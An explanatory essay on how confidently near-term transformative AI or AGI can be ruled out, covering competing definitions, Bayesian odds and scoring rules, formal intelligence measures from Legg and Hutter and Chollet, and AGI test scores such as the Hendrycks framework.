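# How confidently near-term transformative AI can be ruled out, and the problem of defining intelligence so that it can be measured

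## What "ruling out" transformative AI means, and what exactly would be ruled out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The definition does not specify how the system works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related idea defined by ability rather than impact: an AGI matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters put the chance of transformative AI within ten years below one in a thousand, others think it more likely than not, and a few people believe AGI already exists. In this debate, ruling out an event means giving it a probability so low that one would plan as if it will not happen. Sceptics name figures of 1% or 0.1%.

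Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, gave a 2018 talk titled "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" Much of the case for taking an early date seriously then rested on computing power. In another talk that year, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, Brockman (2018) pointed to the computation used in the largest training runs, which had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, and to a system that could compete with professionals at the video game Dota 2. On 3 September 2026, at the press briefing for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, citing The Verge, quoted him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Business Standard's *OpenAI's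 GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally make the claim.

Others disputed this within days. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a puzzle benchmark on which Astra had just scored almost perfectly in one of two test set-ups, but the foundation still wrote, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, a verdict he labelled very tentative (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Two Australian academics objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial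 things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, which testers could check. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the model against. If she is right, more testing would not settle whether Astra is AGI.

Brockman partly agreed with her. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), quoting the remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, read them as an admission that the word has become a marketing term. Earlier in 2026 Brockman had said "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. This figure is an estimate of progress toward AGI, not a probability. Someone could be certain that 75% of the progress has been made and still have no idea whether the rest will take two years or forty.

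Any estimate in this debate combines a definition of transformative AI with a judgment of how likely it is. People whose estimates differ may disagree about only one of these.

### The thresholds that forecasts use

Holden Karnofsky, a longtime co-head of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, supplied the comparison with the industrial revolution in 2016. He narrowed it in 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he gave more than a 10% chance by 2036 to something close enough to "PASTA", a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI forecasts used a threshold based on tasks and their price. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, set his threshold at the point after which plans made today would probably be disrupted. Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic who argues from principle that AGI will not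 come soon, focuses on how a system learns, as does the ARC Prize Foundation in its definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its threshold in terms of work.

| Threshold | What has to be true | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | The world economy and society |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology | Research output without researchers |
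| Open Philanthropy contest, 2023 | AI can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less | Performance and price, task by task |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI could take over the world if misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | A capacity that nobody wants to test, and a growth rate |
| Bouchard | AI learns as humans do | The learning process |
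| ARC Prize | AI can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Experience needed per new skill |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Performance across occupations |

One system could meet some of these standards and miss others. Suppose a model designs drugs, chips and materials so well that technological progress doubles, but it needs millions of examples before it can work in any new field. Karnofsky would probably count it as transformative, and it would immediately satisfy half of Ord's condition, but it would fail the standards of Bouchard and the ARC Prize Foundation. A model that learns a trade from as few lessons as an apprentice needs, but costs $5,000 an hour to run, would learn as people do. It would still miss the contest's condition on cost, and it would change very little in the world until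 the price fell. A cheap and competent model that law or liability keeps out of most workplaces would pass the contest's threshold but leave economic life roughly unchanged.

People already disagree about whether existing systems count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says AGI arrived with the first large language models, because users could ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, does not count the models of 2026 as AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* and explains that they can coexist because generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow area, and the early language models were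 general even though they were barely articulate.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, could be quoted accurately from one interview as either a believer in AGI or a sceptic. He said that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he also said, R&D World reported, that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia "is 0%".

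OpenAI has used more than one test for AGI too. Its charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, and at the Astra launch Brockman offered a personal judgement. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a sharply critical newsletter piece, compares the three and notes that the launch materials did not show how Astra meets the charter's definition. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

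As of October 2026, the strongest systems can solve expert-level mathematics problems, write software and operate a computer toward a goal without a person directing each step, but their abilities remain uneven. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks in a test of multi-step office workflows, by OpenAI's own figures, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it weaker than its predecessor at customer support and at reasoning across long documents.

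Ord thinks the terms can be vague and still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, and rope themselves together in preparation, even though no one can name the step at which they enter it once the mist starts to thicken. He considers it already debatable whether current systems count as AGI. A vague threshold does the least harm to forecasts while it is far off, and a forecaster in 2026 can no longer treat AGI as distant. This is one reason to prefer thresholds of impact, because it is still clear that AI has not reached them.

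Even Ord's own threshold shifts within the essay. He introduces it with examples joined by "or": AI that could take over, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled technological progress. When he states his forecast, he joins takeover and doubled progress with "and". He says the definition is loose, and the difference may not matter much for a forecast as broad as his, but it would matter for a claim that the probability is very small. Anything that meets the "and" version also meets the "or" version, so the "and" version can't be more likely and could be far less likely.

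The same rule limits what a sceptic can conclude. Ruling out the weakest threshold rules out every threshold that entails it, but ruling out a stronger threshold does not rule out the weaker ones. A good argument that no system will learn as humans do by 2036 might justify a probability of 0.1% for that event, but it would leave open the probability of doubled technological progress by 2036. To apply the 0.1% to both, the sceptic must also assume that AI cannot double the pace of technology without learning as humans do. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption, so it should be given its own probability.

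### What a very small probability commits a forecaster to

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The higher the stakes, the lower a credence must be before one can plan as if the event will not happen. People leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 1%, but they would not board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. It is therefore worth distinguishing 1% from 0.1%, even though people in conversation would treat both as "no".

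Odds make the difference visible. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

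The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor. The old odds come from the prior, the probability assigned before considering the specific evidence. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. The prior is very low because a huge number of startups never became anything like Google, and the discussion can then turn to what is special about this one.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% for AGI within ten years and wants to reach 0.1%. The odds have to fall from 1/99 to 1/999, which is a factor of 999/99, or about 10.1. The forecaster therefore needs evidence about ten times likelier if AGI is not coming than if it is. (From a starting point of 10% the required factor is 111.)

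A ratio of ten is demanding because no observation can have a probability above 1, so the observation must have had at most a one-in-ten chance of occurring if AGI does arrive within the decade. Few observations about present-day systems meet that condition. Walsh predicts, for example, that people will find trivial things a child can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would be very likely, say 95%, if AGI were more than ten years away. They would also be quite likely, say 80%, if AGI were eight years away, since a system that far from the goal ought to have gaps. With these illustrative numbers, finding such failures is only about 1.2 times likelier if AGI will not arrive within the decade, and it lowers a 1% credence that AGI will arrive by then to 0.84%. Reaching 0.1% would take about fourteen observations of that strength. They would also have to be independent of one another, and fourteen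 failures with a common cause in the way the model learns are closer to a single observation.

Trust in a forecaster's small probabilities depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of a thousand events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 0.1%, about one happens. Checking this takes a long record. If the real frequency were 1%, ten times the stated one, there would still be a 37% chance that none of 100 such events happened. It takes about 300 events to bring that chance down to 5%. Nobody has 300 settled forecasts about technologies on the scale of the industrial revolution, so evidence that a forecaster is calibrated at 0.1% on this subject has to come from forecasts about other things.

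Calibration is also an incomplete standard, because a forecaster can achieve it without learning anything about individual claims, by giving each one a probability equal to the fraction of all the claims that turn out true. Scoring rules address this by grading each forecast. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability *q* to an event receives ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. Scores are at most zero, and higher is better.

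| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.605 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.908 |

If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best by stating their actual credence. "True probability" is an awkward notion for an event that happens at most once, but it can be read as the credence of someone who weighed all the available evidence correctly.

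Suppose a firm sceptic forecasts 0.1% and another forecaster 10%. If the event does not happen, the sceptic scores better by 0.104. If it does, the sceptic scores worse by 4.605, which is 44 times as much. The sceptic therefore has the better expected score only if the odds of the event are below 1 to 44, or a true probability below about 2.2%. At a true probability of 2%, the sceptic's forecast is too low by a factor of twenty but still has a narrowly better expected score than 10%.

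Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the expected logarithmic score only if the true probability is below about 0.4%. The change adds 0.009 to the score if transformative AI does not arrive and subtracts 2.303 if it does. The gain is small because, when transformative AI does not arrive, lowering a forecast from 10% to 1% already gets about nine tenths of the improvement that lowering it to 0.1% would.

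This arithmetic assumes that both forecasters mean the same event and that someone can say whether it happened. Karnofsky's figure of more than 10% is for the automation of research, so scoring it against a sceptic's 0.1% for human-like learning wouldn't show who forecasts better. Ambiguous wording also limits how low a forecast can reasonably go. A forecaster may give 0.1% to the event as they understand it, yet see a 3% chance that a referee will accept a looser reading. Their credence that the question will resolve "yes" is then about 3%, thirty times higher, purely because of the wording. After the Astra launch, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given no definition and that the model met one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own, as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported. A bet on AGI by the end of 2026 would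 pay out if Huang were the referee but not if Marcus were.

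## Formal definitions of intelligence

A bet on AGI could be settled without a referee if AGI were defined by an equation whose value someone could calculate. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known equation for machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed their common features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

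### Legg and Hutter's measure

The equation is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, so π could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons. An environment μ answers each action with an observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

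V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment over the whole future. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They chose this bound over discounting later rewards at a fixed rate because the rate would have been a free parameter, and they wanted a single definition.

E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. It contains chess, noughts and crosses, and infinitely many games that would not interest people.

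K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. The program has to run on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

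The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Some such rule is needed because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. For example, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

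The measure gives sensible rankings in simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue performs superbly in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all others, so it scores below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might score higher, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses.

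### Why nobody can compute the score

Neither K nor the weights can be computed exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for something requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that an estimate gets closer to the true value with more computing time but never reaches it.

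Legg and Hutter accept this. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern even though nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. For a practical test, they suggest running an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an existing test, works this way with letter sequences. It gives "a, d, g, j" a complexity of 9 and harder sequences higher numbers. But the subject only has to predict, and Legg and Hutter wanted a test in which the agent's actions change what happens next.

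Besides being uncomputable, the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Switching to a different machine can raise a complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant becomes a multiplier in the weights, so a constant of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, though theorists often treat it as harmless.

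A small change in the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose only two environments matter, a guessing game and a maze. Agent A's expected reward is 0.8 in the game and 0.2 in the maze, and agent B's is 0.6 in the game and 0.9 in the maze. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 5. On another machine, the shortest program for the game is 4 bits long and the shortest for the maze is still 5.

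| Reference machine | Weight of the game | Weight of the maze | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
| Second | 1/16 | 1/32 | 0.056 | 0.066 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither agent has changed. A scores higher only if the game counts more than 3.5 times as much as the maze, and a one-bit change in program length lowered that ratio from 4 to 2. Using longer programs would not prevent the reversal. The ratio depends only on the difference between the programs' lengths, so lengths of 103 and 105 bits give the same ranking as 3 and 5.

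Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Hutter's later paper with Jan Leike, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), describes an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, an agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001. A reference machine on which every ordinary program is about ten bits longer can produce such weights. Leike and Hutter push AIXI's score almost to zero by arranging for its first action to be the wrong one. They also prove that choosing the right machine can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

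Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine alters a predictor's total number of errors only by a constant, but AIXI can have no such guarantee. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad starting assumption. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of its own actions. If it starts out wrongly assuming that leaving its routine will end all future reward, it never leaves and so never discovers the mistake.

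Leike and Hutter designed these machines to cause problems, and they call the ones behind their main constructions unnatural. Their theorems don't rule out the possibility that all reasonable machines would give similar rankings of most agents anyone wants to compare. But it is hard to say which machines are reasonable. One attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to require that the machine be easy to simulate on some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine. The equation therefore still depends on human judgement about which problems matter, exercised through the choice of machine.

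### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence always needs a stated scope of tasks and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He explicitly chooses the human range because it is the only one that people can meaningfully assess. Human problem-solving is also limited, since people navigate well in two dimensions, worse in three and hardly at all in four.

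Within the chosen scope, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio:

efficiency = speed of acquiring new skills ÷ (experience + knowledge + built-in structure)

Chollet also considers how hard it is to generalise on each task, so a system gets more credit for coping with situations unlike those it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by his definition.

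His formal set-up separates the learner from the programs it produces. During training, the learner meets a situation, produces a program to handle situations of that kind, receives a score and feedback, and updates itself. The finished program is then evaluated on new situations. When a company trains a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system in this sense, and the finished network is only a "skill program". A high score for the network shows little about intelligence unless one knows how much data and hand-written knowledge went into it, because enough of either can produce skill at any given task.

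Legg and Hutter disagree in part. They do not care how an agent achieves its results, and would accept an impossibly large look-up table if it worked. They also think the definition should ignore how much computation an agent uses, since a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. However, their measure already favours agents that learn from little experience, because a slow learner loses reward while it learns.

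Several of the quantities in Chollet's definition, including built-in knowledge, have no accepted measurement. To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wants a test to presuppose only what humans know from birth. He adopts a list of this knowledge from developmental psychology: objects and basic physics, other agents and their goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry. He acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the list. Built-in knowledge is even harder to measure for a language model trained on much of the internet, because someone would have to determine how much of the training text bears on a task that is supposed to be new.

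Counting examples or hours of practice measures experience only roughly, because one example can carry far more information than another. Chollet's formal treatment uses algorithmic information theory, the same mathematics of shortest programs, so exact values for experience, prior knowledge and difficulty of generalisation are again impossible to compute. It also assumes a fixed universal Turing machine. In practice, researchers can fix a set of tasks, try to keep prior knowledge out of it, and count how many examples or actions a system needs, which is the approach of the ARC-AGI tests.

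Even with a perfect measurement, people could still disagree about what intelligence is. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and does not claim that it is the one true definition.

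### The no free lunch objection

Some critics think that no definition of general intelligence can succeed, because there is no such thing. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which every learning method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, a learner might see the first three digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones and have to predict the last. Whatever the first three digits are, one possible string ends in 0 and one ends in 1. If all strings count equally, every prediction rule is right half the time. A learner can do better only if some strings are more common than others and its assumptions match that pattern.

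Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, apply the theorem to definitions of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They also restate the argument in terms of resources, saying that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's definition describes something infeasible. Their main objection to definitions tied to human abilities is that they are inconsistent, because they treat human intelligence as general when humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, and an easily written program can beat him.

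Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues report that both men think a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, but reply that real brains have limited time and memory and can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions. That is true, but it matters only if the functions brains can't represent are important.

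The no-free-lunch theorem requires every problem to count equally, but in the real world some problems are more likely than others, because objects persist from one moment to the next and the same causes tend to have the same effects. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because it weights environments unequally. These weights also weaken the argument from finite energy. They add up to a finite total, so the environments beyond some level of complexity together contribute very little, and an agent could ignore all of them and still score well. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) goes further, arguing that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth do better here than AIXI would, and that people would not want AIXI to drive them in a car.

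The objection does even less to rule out transformative AI. The no free lunch theorems apply to people as much as to machines, and people brought about the industrial revolution. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that AI can be groundbreaking without being general. They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. Their argument that specialised systems beat general ones bears on what kind of AI would transform the economy, and a collection of specialised systems could do so too.

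Someone has to decide what counts as "important" in their definition, just as someone has to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's sum.

### What the relativity results prove

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this decision part of the definition. An agent counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution that weights the tasks, a rule for scoring performance, and a budget of computation, memory, time and tools. It must also satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom, for example, requires the agent to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Other axioms require the agent to learn during a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills and correctly judge its own chances of success.

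His central theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one set of weights and not under another. To prove it, he takes an agent that does well on one task and badly on a second, then puts all the weight on the first task and then on the second. Less extreme weights can also change the result, as with agent B from the earlier example. If the pass mark is an average of 0.7, B passes with 0.75 when the game and the maze count equally and fails with 0.66 when the game has 80% of the weight.

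This much is sound but unsurprising. Some of Majumdar's stronger claims go beyond his proofs. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weights can destroy AGI status, but his proof shifts more weight than the tolerated failure rate onto a task the agent fails. If the agent may fail 5% of tasks, the proof must shift more than 5% of the weight. A smaller shift is enough only if the agent is already close to the limit. Similarly, his proof that universal robustness is impossible works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

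The result on transfer has a more serious problem, which is that its conclusion contradicts the inequality it rests on. The inequality, which Majumdar borrows, limits the gap between an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks and its expected score on new tasks from the same source. On average the gap is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* is the amount of information the agent has kept from its practice. If *I* is 50 and *n* is 10,000, the limit is 0.1. A smaller *I* lowers the limit, which makes practice scores a better guide to performance on new tasks. Majumdar instead concludes that practice scores are unreliable evidence when *I* is small.

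Majumdar's best-known claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. He bases it on Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend on what a program does rather than on how its code is written. Unless all programs or none have such a property, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If the list of tasks is finite and the agent is deterministic, an examiner could settle the question by running the agent on every task until the budget is spent. Majumdar does not explain why Rice's theorem still applies.

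Even if it does, it rules out only a procedure that works for every agent. No procedure can determine whether every program halts, but mathematicians can prove that many particular programs do. Forecasters don't need proof, and an agent's success on 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks is good evidence about its success rate on the rest. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that improve themselves. Majumdar calls such schemes ill-posed if they depend on a system certifying its own generality, but he allows that a system can still improve its measured performance. A fast transition might require only a series of such improvements.

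Majumdar concludes that AGI timelines are "category errors" unless they specify tasks and a method of evaluation. This is a reason to specify them, but it isn't evidence that near-term AGI is unlikely. Once the tasks, weights, budget and pass mark are fixed, forecasters can estimate when a system will pass, and the answer could be 2028 or never. Majumdar's theorems are not evidence about when that will happen, though a proof that learning human-like behaviour is computationally intractable would be.

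### What a forecaster needs from a definition

Forecasting when something will happen requires a quantity that people can observe, a threshold at which the event counts as having happened, and a basis for projecting the quantity forward. Legg and Hutter's measure, in its pure form, has none of these. Nobody has an exact score for any real system, nobody knows the human score that might serve as the threshold, and there are no past scores from which to project a trend. Chollet's definition does better because human learning on the same tasks provides a natural threshold, and testers can observe part of the ratio by counting examples. Breadth in Majumdar's sense can be measured once someone chooses the tasks and weights, and the psychometric AGI score requires the same choices.

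Definitions based on impact avoid some of this work. Economic statistics already combine millions of different goods and services, weighted by market price, and a forecaster can name a growth rate that would count as transformative. But growth may barely change until the transformation has begun, so its past trend gives little warning. Test scores change earlier, but using them requires a second uncertain judgement, about how much a given score would change the economy.

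The weights that a definition of AGI gives to different kinds of task can alone decide whether a forecast falls within the next ten years. Suppose that AI systems now succeed at 60% of software tasks, rising by 10 percentage points a year, and at 20% of physical tasks, rising by 5 points a year. Two forecasters expect both trends to continue until they reach 100%, and both define AGI as a weighted average success rate of 90%. The forecaster who gives software tasks 80% of the weight predicts AGI in six years, while the one who weights both kinds of task equally predicts it in twelve.

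## Tests and thresholds for declaring AGI reached

### A score built from human intelligence tests

Anyone testing for AGI has to choose the tasks, their weights and the pass mark. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the tests psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. The 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the sceptic Gary Marcus.

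The framework rests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many kinds of mental test and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory arranges the results in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from sixteen broad abilities, left out six physical or sensory ones, and built ten domains from the rest.

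Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among its narrower tests. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
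| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
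| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is strong where training data are plentiful, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning that it could not carry what it learned in one session into later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

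The definition specifies tasks but not a fixed list of questions, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different totals, and new models do not get a score automatically. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, too few to establish a trend.

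The pass mark of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, so a typical university graduate could fall short despite being a "well-educated adult". In October 2025 the authors thought AI was unlikely to reach 100% within a year.

### What an average can hide

A system can score 90% on this test while completely lacking one of the ten abilities, such as long-term memory storage, if it gets full marks in the other nine. This is because Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, would give the weakest domain more influence. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals, would give it still more.

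| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0% | 79.4% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. In people, he points out, abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable long-term memory. He treats the three means as members of one family:

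M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and the exponent p sets how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati's own measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

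Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They warn that the total could mislead, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati's alternative has a problem with zeros. GPT-5 scores zero in one domain, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16%, based on an arithmetic total of 58% where the definition now gives 57%. The result depends heavily on the number he picks. With the GPT-5 scores in the first table, a floor of 0.0001% gives 15%, while a floor of 1% gives 39%.

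The same sensitivity makes the geometric mean a poor guide to progress. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 1% and nothing else changed, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 39%. A further rise in the memory score to 30% would bring the geometric mean only to 54%. The arithmetic mean would go from 57.0% to 57.1% and then to 60%, which reflects the improvement more sensibly.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the model version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the puzzles cover one kind of reasoning and the best scores on them passed 90% within a year.

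The choice of mean also matters less for declaring AGI than for describing how far away it is. Under any of these formulas, a system's mean is 100% if it scores 100% in every domain, and lower if it scores zero in any of them. The dispute is about how to interpret the 57% score, which, like Brockman's estimate of 70 to 80%, does not show how long the remaining progress will take.

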